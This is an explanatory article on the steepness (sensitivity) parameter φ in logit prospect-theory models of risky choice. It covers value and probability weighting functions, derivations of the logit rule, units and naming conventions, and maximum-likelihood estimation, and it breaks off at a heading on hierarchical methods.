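# The Steepness Parameter in Logit Prospect-Theory Models: What It Measures and How It Is Estimated

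## What are prospect theory and the logit choice rule, and why are they used together?

Prospect theory is a model of how people choose between risky options. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979, after experiments had found many choices that violated expected utility theory, then the standard account among economists. Prospect theory assigns each option a number based on a person's attitudes to money and chance, and predicts that the person will choose the option with the highest number.

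But people offered the same two options twice quite often choose differently the second time. Researchers who fit prospect theory to experimental choices therefore add a choice rule, which converts the difference between the two options' values into a probability. A common one is the logit rule, which has one parameter, the steepness φ (also called sensitivity, precision or inverse temperature). The steepness sets how fast the probability of choosing an option rises as that option's advantage grows. Every choice is close to a coin toss when φ is near zero, while a high φ makes the choice almost certain even if the advantage is small.

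### How prospect theory values a gamble

A gamble, also called a prospect or a lottery, is an option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a 50 percent chance of 100 units of money and otherwise nothing. A sure 30 units also counts as a gamble, with one outcome that has probability 1. When researchers combine prospect theory with a choice rule, they usually use cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed in *Advances in Prospect Theory* to repair and extend the 1979 model.

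In prospect theory, people first evaluate outcomes as gains or losses relative to a neutral reference point, rather than evaluating their total wealth after the gamble. In laboratory gambles the reference point is normally zero, meaning neither winning nor losing anything. Outside the laboratory it can be hard to identify, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that there is no formal theory of the framing stage, in which the reference point is set.

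Next, a value function v turns each gain or loss into subjective value. The usual choice is a power function with an exponent α and a loss-aversion factor λ:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

An exponent below 1 makes the curve flatten as amounts grow. With α = 0.73, the first 10 units add about 5.4 to subjective value, while the step from 90 to 100 adds about 2.1. The factor λ multiplies every loss, so λ = 2 means that a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman found direct evidence for a λ of about 2 when they asked people how large a prize would make an even chance of winning or losing acceptable. The median answer was $101 against a possible loss of $50 and $202 against one of $100.

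Prospect theory also transforms probabilities, using a probability weighting function w(p). *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) shows why with an example. Someone who would rather have $100,000 for sure than toss a coin for $300,000 may well prefer one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000. In both comparisons the larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. But the drop from certainty to an even chance feels far larger than the drop from two chances in a million to one.

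Prelec derived a family of curves with this property from conditions on preferences. The two-parameter member is

w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ).

The function w(p) takes the natural logarithm of p, drops the minus sign, raises the result to the power γ, multiplies by δ, restores the minus sign and exponentiates. If γ and δ both equal 1, these steps cancel and w(p) equals p. If γ is below 1, the curve is an inverted S that overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, and a smaller γ makes the distortion stronger. A larger δ lowers the curve. With γ = 0.65 and δ = 0.88, a 1 percent chance receives a weight of about 0.09, a 10 percent chance about 0.22 and a 90 percent chance about 0.82. When δ is 1, the curve always crosses the diagonal, the line on which weight equals probability, at 1/e (about 0.37), but other values of δ move the crossing. The crossing at 1/e is close to the value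 of about one third that Prelec reads off earlier empirical estimates.

The letters used for these parameters differ from paper to paper. Prelec calls the curvature α and the height β. Tversky and Kahneman used a different weighting function with a single parameter, called γ for gains and δ for losses, so their δ is not a height parameter.

The cumulative version of prospect theory turns the curve w into a weight for each outcome by applying it to the chance of doing *at least that well*. The best gain gets w of its own probability. Every other gain gets w of the chance of winning that amount or more, minus w of the chance of winning strictly more. Losses work the same way, counted from the worst one upward. This method avoids a problem with applying w to each probability separately, which can overvalue a gamble with many outcomes. Suppose a gamble has ten equally likely prizes, from 91 up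 to 100 units. Each has a 10 percent chance and so a weight of 0.22. The ten weights add up to 2.2, so the gamble is valued at more than twice as much as a sure 100, even though the sure 100 is at least as good whatever happens.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate these rank-dependent weights with one roll of a die, in which the player wins the number rolled in dollars if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. The weight on winning $6 is w(1/6), the weight on winning $4 is w(1/3) − w(1/6), and the weight on winning $2 is w(1/2) − w(1/3). With the parameter values used above, these weights are about 0.28, 0.12 and 0.11. The three prizes are equally likely, but the largest carries more than twice the weight of either other prize. If the same curve applies to losses, the $5 loss also carries more than twice the weight of either smaller loss.

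The prospect value V of a gamble is the sum of its outcome values, each multiplied by its weight. Many experiments use gambles with only two outcomes, x with probability p and y otherwise, and for these the formula is short. If both outcomes are gains or both are losses, and x is the one further from zero, then

V = w(p)·v(x) + (1 − w(p))·v(y).

If one outcome is a gain and the other a loss, each takes its own weight:

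V = w(p)·v(x) + w(1 − p)·v(y).

In this mixed case, the two weights need not add up to 1. When y is zero, the second term is also zero, so the value of a simple chance of winning x is w(p) times x^α.

### What the 1992 theory left out

Tversky and Kahneman stated their theory in deterministic form. A person prefers gamble A to gamble B, or is indifferent, exactly when V(A) is at least as large as V(B). The theory does not allow for a person's preference between the same two gambles to vary from one occasion to the next, and it has no steepness parameter.

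Their method of estimation did not need one either. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student said whether each was better or worse than the gamble. A second set of seven amounts, more closely spaced, then narrowed the range. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest the student rejected as the certainty equivalent, the amount of cash worth as much as the gamble. For a 50% chance of $100, the median certainty equivalent was $36. They then fitted curves to each student's certainty equivalents by nonlinear regression, and the median estimates, α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, have become the textbook values for prospect theory.

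The errors in this kind of regression are in dollars and measure how far a stated price lies from the fitted one. The published model has no rule for converting them into the probability that a student takes a gamble over a particular sum. The procedure also removed some of the inconsistency before the analysis, because the computer rejected contradictory answers, such as accepting a smaller sum than one the student had already refused. Students were still inconsistent between sessions. Six of the gambles appeared twice, on different days, and the correlation between a student's first and second certainty equivalents averaged only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman describe individual choices as "quite noisy".

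### Why a choice rule has to be added

Evidence that this noise has a regular form is four decades older than cumulative prospect theory. The best-known example comes from *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951), which tested whether the utility of money could be measured in real people. The experiment ran from February to May 1949, according to *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* (Moscati, 2016). Ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen started each session with a dollar. A card showed them a hand of poker dice and a prize, and they knew the odds of beating that hand with a roll of five dice. They could decline or play, and if they played, they won the prize by beating the hand and lost 5 cents otherwise.

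The participants faced the same offers repeatedly, so Mosteller and Nogee could count how often each person accepted. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, reproduces the record of one participant, B-I, for bets with about a one-in-three chance of winning. B-I always declined at prizes of 5 and 7 cents and always accepted at 16 cents. In between, the share of acceptances rose smoothly with the prize. As one would expect, B-I wavered around the prize at which such a bet breaks even on average, roughly 10 cents.

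Prospect theory alone predicts that B-I should refuse every time below some critical prize and accept every time above it. In the record, acceptance rises gradually with the prize, which a model with fixed values and no random element cannot reproduce. The critical prize may have shifted from session to session, which would also produce a gradual rise when the sessions are averaged, but then the values would not be fixed.

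Later experiments measured the inconsistency more simply, by asking the same question twice and counting choice reversals. Stott collects eight such studies, published between 1989 and 2000, and puts the typical range at 10 to 30 percent. The individual rates range from 12 percent, in a study of 40 people by Enrica Carbone and John Hey, to 33 percent, in a study that used gambles with three outcomes. Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people 100 questions and repeated them a week or so later, and about a quarter of the answers changed. Reversal rates vary considerably between people and between questions. Some of Hey and Orme's participants never changed an answer, while others changed half of them, the rate that tossing a coin would produce. In Carbone and Hey's data, some questions produced no reversals and others had a reversal rate of 40 percent.

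A person who picks one of two options with a fixed probability of 0.85, independently on two occasions, will reverse about a quarter of the time. A reversal rate of 25 percent is therefore compatible with a fairly strong tendency to choose one option. But it still rules out a deterministic model, which predicts the same choice on both occasions and so is wrong once whenever the person switches. If a quarter of the repeated choices reverse, such a model can predict at most 87.5 percent of the choices correctly, whatever the values of α, λ, γ and δ.

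### The logit rule and where it came from

A choice rule takes the two prospect values and returns the probability of choosing A. Stott requires this probability to lie between 0 and 1 and never to fall when V(A) rises. The order in which the options appear must also make no difference, so the probability of A over B and the probability of B over A add up to 1. Two options of equal value are therefore each chosen with probability one half.

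The logit rule meets these conditions by making the log-odds of choosing A proportional to the value difference:

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = φ·(V(A) − V(B)).

Solving for the probability gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ·(V(A) − V(B)))).

Under the logit rule, the choice probability is an S-shaped function of the value difference. It equals one half when the difference is zero and levels off towards 0 and 1. Stott draws a curve of this type through B-I's acceptances. The logit rule is one of several choice rules, and some of the others use the ratio of the two values or a constant error rate.

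The ideas behind the logit choice rule come from psychology and are much older than prospect theory. Dagsvik (2006), in *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty*, traces the idea that choice probability depends on a difference between two values to Gustav Fechner, who published his main work on measuring sensation in 1860. A person who judges several times which of two lights is brighter will not always give the same answer. In 1927 Louis Leon Thurstone attributed this to fluctuations in attention and sensitivity, and he used the frequencies of the answers to rank the lights. Moscati shows that Mosteller and Nogee borrowed this method to give indifference an observable meaning, defining a participant as indifferent to a bet that he accepts half the time.

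The logit formula goes back to Duncan Luce in 1959. Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available, a condition called independence from irrelevant alternatives. Each option then has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing A from a pair is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we add Fechner's idea that only the difference V(A) − V(B) matters, the ratio of the two strengths must depend on that difference alone, and the exponential is the only smooth function with this property. An option's strength must therefore be exp(φV). Dividing the numerator and denominator by A's strength gives the logit formula, which Stott notes is the only smooth rule that satisfies both requirements.

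Economists adopted the formula through Daniel McFadden, who developed conditional logit analysis in the 1970s and used it to forecast the use of public transport, among other things, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's page *Daniel L. McFadden*. In Access Magazine, McFadden credits the work of Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. He had in mind a population whose tastes vary, so a probability of 0.7 is the share of people who choose an option. In an experiment with repeated questions, the same number can mean that one person chooses the option seven times out of ten. The formula is the same in both cases. A person's values may also stay fixed while the choice itself is random, or the values may fluctuate while the person always takes whichever option looks better at that moment. Both processes produce the same logit curve if the noise has the right shape.

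The combined model uses the prospect value V in place of the utility in Luce's and McFadden's work, which was not developed with prospect theory in mind. The fit to data gives some support for this substitution. Stott tested 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and choice rule on the choices of 96 people. The combination with the best average rank used a power value function, the logit rule and the one-parameter version of Prelec's weighting function. The two-parameter version did almost as well.

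### An even chance of 100 against a sure 30

A single choice is enough to show the whole calculation. Option A is a 50 percent chance of 100 units and otherwise nothing, and option B is a sure 30 units. The parameter values, α = 0.73, γ = 0.65, δ = 0.88 and φ = 0.30, are pooled estimates from *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023), which fitted one set of parameters to the choices of 142 people as if a single person had made them all. Loss aversion plays no part because neither option can lead to a loss.

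The first step is to calculate the weight for a probability of 0.5. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693. Removing the minus sign and raising the result to the power 0.65 gives 0.788, multiplying by 0.88 gives 0.693 again, and exp(−0.693) is 0.50. The weight equals the probability almost exactly because the two parameters happen to put the crossing point of the curve at one half. With δ = 1, the weight would have been 0.45.

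The remaining steps are these:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning 100 | 100^0.73 | 28.8 |
| Prospect value of the gamble | 0.50 × 28.8 | 14.4 |
| Prospect value of the sure amount | 30^0.73 | 12.0 |
| Value difference | 14.4 − 12.0 | 2.44 |
| Log-odds of choosing the gamble | 0.30 × 2.44 | 0.732 |
| Probability of choosing the gamble | 1 / (1 + exp(−0.732)) | 0.675 |

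Without the last two rows, the model would predict that everyone with these parameters always takes the gamble. Including them lowers that to about two choices in three, with the rest going to the sure 30.

The two options would have equal value, and each would be chosen with probability one half, if the sure amount were 14.4 raised to the power 1/0.73, or about 38.7 units. That is not far from the median of $36 that Tversky and Kahneman's students gave for the same even chance of 100, although their exponent of 0.88 and their weighting function are both different. The steepness does not affect this break-even amount. It determines only how quickly the probability moves away from one half as the sure amount rises above or falls below 38.7.

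## What does the steepness parameter do to the predicted choices?

Under the logit rule, the log-odds of choosing an option increase linearly with its value advantage over the alternative, with slope φ. Each extra unit of value therefore multiplies the odds by exp(φ). With φ = 0.30, an option one value unit better than the alternative has odds of 1.35 to 1 of being chosen, and an option ten units better has odds of about 20 to 1.

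The probability does not rise in a straight line. Write D for the value difference V(A) − V(B) and p for the probability of choosing A. Differentiating the logit formula gives

dp/dD = φ·p·(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is largest, at one quarter, when p is one half, so the curve is steepest at indifference, where its slope is φ/4. With φ = 0.30, the slope there is 0.075. The first unit of advantage raises the probability from 50 to about 57 percent, while the eleventh raises it only from 95.3 to 96.4 percent.

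Solving the formula for the value difference D that produces a choice probability p gives D = ln[p/(1 − p)]/φ. With φ = 0.30, a person chooses the better option 75 percent of the time if it is 3.7 value units ahead, and 95 percent of the time if it is 9.8 units ahead. Doubling φ halves both differences. In the example of an even chance of 100, with φ = 0.30, the probability of gambling falls from 75 to 25 percent as the sure amount rises from 26 to 53. With φ = 1, it falls by the same amount as the sure amount rises from 35 to 43. Both ranges contain the break-even amount of 38.7.

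### From coin-flipping to certainty

If φ is zero, the log-odds are zero whatever the options are worth, so the person chooses each option with probability one half. As φ grows without limit, the log-odds go to plus infinity when A is better and to minus infinity when B is better. In the limit, the person always takes the higher-valued option, as in the original deterministic theory, and only exact ties remain at one half. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, use this range to describe decisions under a deadline. In their model, the noise shrinks as the person has more time to deliberate, and with unlimited time the person is certain to pick a best option.

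At any finite φ, the model predicts that a person will sometimes choose the worse option, however bad it is. For example, if the person can take either a 50 percent chance of 100 or a sure 100, the model predicts that they will gamble 1.3 percent of the time with φ = 0.30 and 24 percent of the time with φ = 0.08.

The steepness never changes which option a person is predicted to choose more often. For any positive φ, the product φD has the same sign as D, so A's probability exceeds one half exactly when V(A) exceeds V(B). Dagsvik defines a person as preferring one lottery to another "in the aggregate sense" if the probability of choosing the first is above one half. By that definition, φ has no effect on which lottery a person prefers in the model.

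Changing φ alone therefore does not affect a common measure of model performance, the percentage of choices predicted correctly. Kovalenko and colleagues fitted logit prospect theory to each participant and correctly predicted an average of 73 percent of the choices in a second session. They counted a prediction as correct if the participant chose the option to which the model gave the higher probability. Any other positive φ, with the remaining parameters unchanged, would have produced the same 73 percent.

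With two options, the better one gains exactly the probability that the other loses. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, shows that with more options, one that is good but not the best can gain probability and then lose it as φ rises. For example, if three options are worth 10, 9 and 0 value units, the second has a probability of 0.33 when φ is 0, 0.41 when φ is 0.30 and 0.27 when φ is 1. It first gains probability from the worst option, then loses it to the best.

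### The same choice at different levels of steepness

In the choice between an even chance of 100 and a sure 30, the gamble's value was 2.44 units higher. Holding that difference fixed isolates the effect of φ. Two of the values of φ in the table below, 0.41 and 0.08, are Kovalenko and colleagues' estimates for participants who mostly chose with the majority (about three quarters) and those who did so less often.

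Steepness also affects how often the model predicts a person will change their answer when asked the same question again. Suppose the person chooses A with probability p both times, and the second answer does not depend on the first. They switch from A to B with probability p(1 − p) and from B to A with probability (1 − p)p, so the chance of a reversal is 2p(1 − p).

| φ | Probability of choosing the gamble | Chance of a reversal on a repeat |
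|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| no limit | 1 | 0 |

The reversal rate, 2p(1 − p), is a poor guide to φ when p is near one half, because it changes little there. Raising φ from 0.08 to 0.30 increases the probability of gambling by 13 percentage points but lowers the chance of a reversal by only 6.

Kovalenko and colleagues tested the formula on participants who answered the same 91 questions twice, about two weeks apart. On average, people changed just over 29 percent of their answers. For each question, the researchers set p to the share of participants who chose the more popular option. Without any fitting, the formula captured the main pattern, that people rarely reversed when the majority was large. But it predicted too many reversals, especially on questions that split the group almost evenly.

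Differences between people can explain the excess. If half of a group always takes A and the other half always takes B, the share choosing A is one half and the formula predicts 50 percent reversals, yet nobody switches. The formula applies to one person's probability, so using a group's share instead overstates the reversals whenever people differ. The formula also assumes that nobody remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent.

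### Deriving the rule from random noise

The logit rule can be derived by assuming that a person always takes the option that looks better at the moment of choice but sees each value with a random error. The person compares V(A) + ε_A with V(B) + ε_B, so the probability of choosing A is the probability that ε_B − ε_A is at most D, where D = V(A) − V(B). Any assumption about how the errors are distributed implies a choice curve, and one such assumption gives the logit curve.

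Lurkin works through that case in the lecture slides *Binary choice*. Both errors are drawn independently from an extreme value distribution, also called the Gumbel or double exponential distribution, which has a longer tail on the right. The probability that an error is at most c is exp(−exp(−φc)). The difference between two such errors follows the logistic distribution, which is symmetric. The probability that this difference is at most D is 1/(1 + exp(−φD)), which is the logit rule.

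Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a proof that amounts to a race between two alarm clocks. Let Y_A and Y_B be independent random waiting times with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1. The quantity −ln(Y_A)/φ then has exactly the extreme value distribution above, so it can serve as the error on A, and likewise for B. Option A looks better when

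φV(A) − ln Y_A > φV(B) − ln Y_B.

Exponentiating both sides and inverting them turns this into

Y_A / exp(φV(A)) < Y_B / exp(φV(B)).

Each side is now the waiting time of a clock that rings at random, at an average rate of exp(φV(A)) for one and exp(φV(B)) for the other. The chance that a clock rings first is its own rate divided by the sum of the two rates:

P(A) = exp(φV(A)) / [exp(φV(A)) + exp(φV(B))].

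This is another way of writing the logit rule.

The derivation also shows how much noise a given φ implies. Each error has a variance of π²/(6φ²). The difference between two independent errors has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is π/(φ√3), or about 1.81/φ. With φ = 0.30, the standard deviation is about 6 value units. The gamble's advantage over the sure 30 is 2.44, less than half of that, so the noise leads to the sure 30 being chosen about a third of the time.

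Lurkin and Yellott give different reasons for assuming that errors follow an extreme value distribution rather than a normal one. Lurkin cites a theorem that the largest of many independent random influences, such as mood or experience, approximately follows an extreme value distribution. Yellott argues from choice itself, using the example of a person who may take one drink from a table with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the table instead held ten identical servings of each, the chance of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. Yellott proved that extreme value errors are the only independent, identically distributed errors that guarantee this.

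Choices between two options cannot confirm that the errors follow an extreme value distribution, because these choices depend only on the difference between the errors. The mirror image of that distribution, which has its longer tail on the left, yields the same logistic difference (*Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, 2024). The two distributions predict different choices only when there are three or more options. Most prospect-theory estimates come from two-option experiments, where the assumption that matters is that the difference is logistic.

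Replacing the logistic noise on the value difference with normal noise that has the same standard deviation of 6 changes the predicted probability of taking the gamble only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66.

### Luce's axiom as a second route

The other derivation, by Luce, starts from a condition on the choice probabilities, now known as the choice axiom, rather than from assumptions about errors. Suppose a person can choose among lotteries A, B and C. The axiom requires the probability of choosing A to equal the probability of choosing either A or B from the three, multiplied by the probability of choosing A when only A and B are on offer. It is as if the person first narrowed the options to a shortlist and then chose from it without any further influence from C.

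The same equation holds for B, with the same first factor. Dividing one equation by the other cancels that factor, so the odds of A against B are the same with or without C. This is the independence condition behind Luce's strengths, which are unique except that all of them can be multiplied by the same constant.

If a person chooses A over B at odds of 2 to 1 and B over C at odds of 3 to 1, the logit rule gives the three options strengths in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. The odds of choosing A over C must then be 6 to 1, a probability of 85.7 percent. Normally distributed errors would imply 86.5 percent. Yellott reports that Luce published a table in 1959 showing how little the two theories differ for pairs.

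Luce's axiom contains neither prospect values nor φ. The steepness enters only with the further assumption, which Helzner makes explicit, that an option's strength is exp(φV). Luce's strengths are then the ringing rates of the alarm clocks, so the two derivations give the same formula. According to Train's *Logit* (2012), the full connection was established 15 years after Luce's derivation. Anthony Marley showed that extreme value errors lead to the formula, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974.

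### The unit in which φ is measured

The log-odds have no units, and the value difference is in units of subjective value, so the steepness φ must be "per unit of subjective value". Multiplying all values by a constant and dividing φ by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. For this reason, Lurkin explains, choices alone cannot reveal the variance of the errors. The modeller has to fix the scale by convention, often by setting φ to 1 and letting the size of the values account for the steepness.

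In prospect theory, writing the value function as v(x) = x^α implicitly sets the scale of value, because a gain of one unit of money then has a value of 1 whatever α is. The estimate of φ therefore depends on the unit of money. With α = 0.73, recording the same amounts in hundredths of that unit would multiply every value by 100^0.73, or 28.8, and reduce the estimate of φ from 0.30 to about 0.01.

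The size of φ also depends on how the value function is written. Some economists write the value of a gain as x^r/r instead of x^r, and *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) notes that the two forms imply the same choices once the noise parameter is rescaled. With an exponent of 0.73, dividing by r makes all values 37 percent larger and turns a φ of 0.30 into 0.22. Helzner avoids the ambiguity by setting the utility of the best outcome in an experiment to 1 and the worst to 0. If those outcomes are 100 units and nothing, the φ of 0.30 becomes 8.7.

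A different exponent also changes the values, which affects how to read the φ of 0.08 in the table. That estimate comes from a group with an exponent of 0.86. With all of that group's parameters, the model gives the gamble a probability of 0.66 rather than 0.55.

### Names and inverse forms

Researchers use many names and letters for the steepness parameter, φ. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which fits prospect theory to the choices of language models, calls it both "decisiveness" and "precision". *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making* calls it "choice consistency", and *Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines* calls it "inverse temperature".

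Other papers use the inverse of φ. The model in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) divides the value difference by a temperature T, so φ is 1/T and a high T means erratic choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues divide by a noise parameter they call λ, the usual letter for loss aversion. Helzner warns against confusing the choice model's temperature with a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it generates text.

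| What the paper reports | Value that means random choice | How to obtain φ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, precision, decisiveness, choice consistency or inverse temperature | 0 | Use the number as it stands |
| Temperature or noise that divides the value difference | Infinitely large | 1 divided by the number |
| Standard deviation of logistic noise on the value difference | Infinitely large | 1.81 divided by the number |
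| Standard deviation of normal noise on the value difference | Infinitely large | Roughly 1.6 to 1.8 divided by the number |

The last row is approximate because the logistic and normal curves differ slightly. The range comes from *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables*, which gives it as the usual ratio of logit coefficients to those of probit models, their counterparts with normal errors.

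The formula shows what the parameter does more reliably than its name. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives* has a "temperature" τ that multiplies the value and makes choices random at zero, so τ is φ rather than its inverse. *Anxiety promotes memory for mood-congruent faces but does not alter loss aversion* equates its sensitivity parameter with the maximal slope of the logistic curve, but the parameter is the slope of the log-odds, and the maximal slope of the probability curve is a quarter of that.

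Some models omit the multiplier φ. *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses* estimates the decision weight w(1/2) without it, using participants' choices to accept or reject gambles with an even chance of a gain or a loss. Because this weight multiplies gains and losses alike, the estimate is φ times the weight, and does not by itself measure how people treat a probability of one half.

Even after conversion, two steepness estimates may be in different units. The neural study treated value as proportional to money, so its τ is per unit of money. The φ of 0.30 goes with a value function that has an exponent of 0.73, so it is per unit of subjective value, and a gain of 100 has a value of 28.8 rather than 100.

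## How is the steepness estimated from a set of choices?

An experiment records which option a person chose on each occasion, but not how strongly they preferred it. Researchers usually estimate φ from these choices by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the observed choices most probable.

### The likelihood of ten choices

Suppose a person faces the choice between an even chance of 100 and a sure 30 ten times, and takes the gamble seven times. Hold the prospect values fixed, so that the value difference is 2.44 and only φ is unknown. Each time, the logit rule gives the gamble a probability of p = 1/(1 + exp(−2.44φ)). If the ten answers are independent, the probability of this record is

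L(φ) = p^7·(1 − p)^3.

This function is the likelihood. It rises from 0.0010 at φ = 0 to 0.0022 at φ = 0.35, then falls to 0.0003 at φ = 1, because a person with such a steep choice curve would rarely turn the gamble down as often as three times in ten. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of φ at the peak, 0.35.

Most experiments use many different pairs of gambles, and each choice then contributes its own factor. For pair j, let D_j be the value difference between A and B, let p_j be the predicted probability of choosing A, and let y_j be 1 if the person took A and 0 if they took B. Researchers add up logarithms, because a product of many probabilities is inconveniently small:

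ln L = Σ [y_j·ln p_j + (1 − y_j)·ln(1 − p_j)].

Differentiating with respect to φ and setting the result to zero gives the condition for the peak:

Σ D_j·y_j = Σ D_j·p_j.

The left side adds up the value differences in the pairs where the person took A. The right side is the expected value of that sum under the model, and the estimate is the φ that makes the two sides equal. When all ten choices are between the same two options, D_j cancels and p must equal the observed share of 0.7. The estimate is therefore ln(0.7/0.3)/2.44, or 0.35. If the person had chosen the gamble six times out of ten, the estimate would have been 0.17, and eight times would have given 0.57. One different choice would therefore have roughly halved the estimate or raised it by almost two thirds.

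The standard error comes from how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak:

standard error = 1 / √(Σ D_j²·p_j·(1 − p_j)).

For the ten choices, the sum is 10 × 2.44² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 12.5, and the standard error is 0.28. An approximate 95 percent interval runs from −0.21 to 0.90. It includes zero, the steepness at which a person picks either option with equal probability, so we cannot rule out random choice from these ten answers. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 320 repetitions of the same question.

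In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) build the log-likelihood the same way for a probit model, using 100 choices per person.

### Searching for five parameters at once

The estimate of φ depends on a person's prospect values, which researchers don't know in advance. If the exponent in the example were 0.88 (the median in Tversky and Kahneman's study) instead of 0.73, the value difference would be 8.8, and choosing the gamble seven times in ten would give a φ of 0.10. Researchers therefore estimate φ together with α, λ, γ and δ.

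A computer has to search for the five estimates because no formula gives them directly. It starts from a trial set of values, calculates the prospect value of both gambles in every pair, converts each difference into a probability and adds up the log-likelihood. It then changes the values and recalculates until it finds no further improvement. Kovalenko and colleagues used the Nelder–Mead simplex method, which needs no derivatives. With five parameters, this method keeps six trial sets and repeatedly tests replacements for the worst one.

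The log-likelihood has at most one peak when the prospect values are held fixed, so any reasonable search will find it. With all five parameters free, it can have several peaks, and a search that only moves uphill may stop at a lower one. The usual precaution is to run the search from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Kovalenko and colleagues chose their starting values with a preliminary tabu search, which explores possible values by moving step by step between neighbouring candidates.

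### Four ways to treat a group of people

Researchers usually have choices from many people and must decide how similar to assume those people are. θ denotes the set of five parameters, and L_i(θ) is the likelihood of person i's choices. The four common methods differ in how they use the likelihoods of the N people.

| Method | Objective function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | L_1(θ) × L_2(θ) × … × L_N(θ), with the same θ for everyone | One φ for the group |
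| Individual | L_i(θ_i), maximised separately for each person | One φ per person |
| Hierarchical maximum likelihood | L_i(θ_i) × g(θ_i), where g is a distribution estimated beforehand from the whole group | One φ per person, with some or all parameters drawn towards typical values |
| Hierarchical Bayesian | The product over all people of L_i(θ_i) × g(θ_i given μ, σ), times a prior for μ and σ | A range of plausible values for each person and for the group |

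In the last row, μ and σ describe the centre and spread of the parameters in the group. Researchers using the Bayesian method normally report the whole posterior distribution, which is proportional to this product, rather than only its peak.

Pooling gives the most precise estimates because it uses every choice to estimate only five parameters. Kovalenko and colleagues fitted their pooled model to 12,922 choices from the first session. The model described the group well. Across the 91 pairs, the correlation between the predicted and observed shares of people choosing an option was 0.93, both in that session and in the second, which they had not used for fitting.

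Estimating the parameters separately for each person allows people to differ, but each person's choices then have to determine all five parameters. Kovalenko and colleagues warn that changing a single answer can sometimes change the estimates greatly. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox used simulations to measure how much this imprecision harms prediction. Each simulated person had constant parameters and made 100 choices, followed by 50 more involving a different set of prizes. The true choice probabilities could explain 60 or 70 percent of the variation between people in how often they took the safer gamble in those 50 choices. Probabilities estimated from each person's first 100 choices explained barely 10 percent. Counting how often each person had taken the safer gamble in the first 100 choices predicted much better than these estimates, even though the fitted model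 had generated the data.

Wilcox simulated expected utility and rank-dependent models, which have no loss aversion. The results were worse for the rank-dependent model, which has more parameters, so there is little reason to expect individual fits of prospect theory to do better at this sample size.

### Why pooling lowers the steepness

When two people answer the same question differently, a pooled model can explain the difference only as randomness in the choice. It therefore treats differences in taste as noise, and its estimate of φ is too low.

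Pooling choices from people with different exponents can produce a finite φ even when each person is perfectly consistent, which corresponds to an unlimited φ. Suppose three people always choose the option they value more. All three give an even chance a decision weight of one half, but their exponents are 0.55, 0.73 and 1, so they value an even chance of winning 100 at a sure 28, 39 and 50 respectively. Two of them gamble when the alternative is a sure 33, and only one does when it is a sure 45. The pooled share of gambles therefore falls from two thirds to one third, almost exactly as it would for a single person with an exponent of 0.73 and a φ of about 0.42.

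Asking the three people the same questions a hundred times would make the pooled estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.42. Clustering, a common statistical correction that Harrison and Swarthout mention, also leaves the estimates unchanged. It changes the standard errors to account for several answers coming from the same person.

If individuals are inconsistent, the pooled curve is an average of S-shaped curves centred on different break-even amounts, so it is flatter than the typical individual curve. A pooled φ therefore reflects both inconsistency within people and disagreement between them, and choices that each person made only once are not enough to separate the two.

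Pooling can also distort the other parameters. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, simulated a decision maker whose exponent α varied from one choice to the next by up to 0.5 in either direction, and fitted a logit model that assumed a constant α. The estimates of α were too high for strongly risk-averse decision makers and too low for risk-neutral ones, who appeared risk-averse. When γ varied instead, its estimate was always below the true average, so a decision maker who on average treated probabilities correctly appeared to overweight small ones. Bhatia and Loomes studied fluctuation within one person, but a group whose members have different, constant exponents would produce the same choice shares, so pooled estimates can be biased in the same way.

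Kovalenko and colleagues found evidence of such differences among their participants. They calculated how often each person chose with the majority in the two sessions, and rejected the hypothesis that these rates came from a single normally distributed population (p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁷). Their pooled φ of 0.30 is therefore probably lower than a typical participant's steepness, if both are expressed in the same units of value.

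### Hierarchical maximum likelihood

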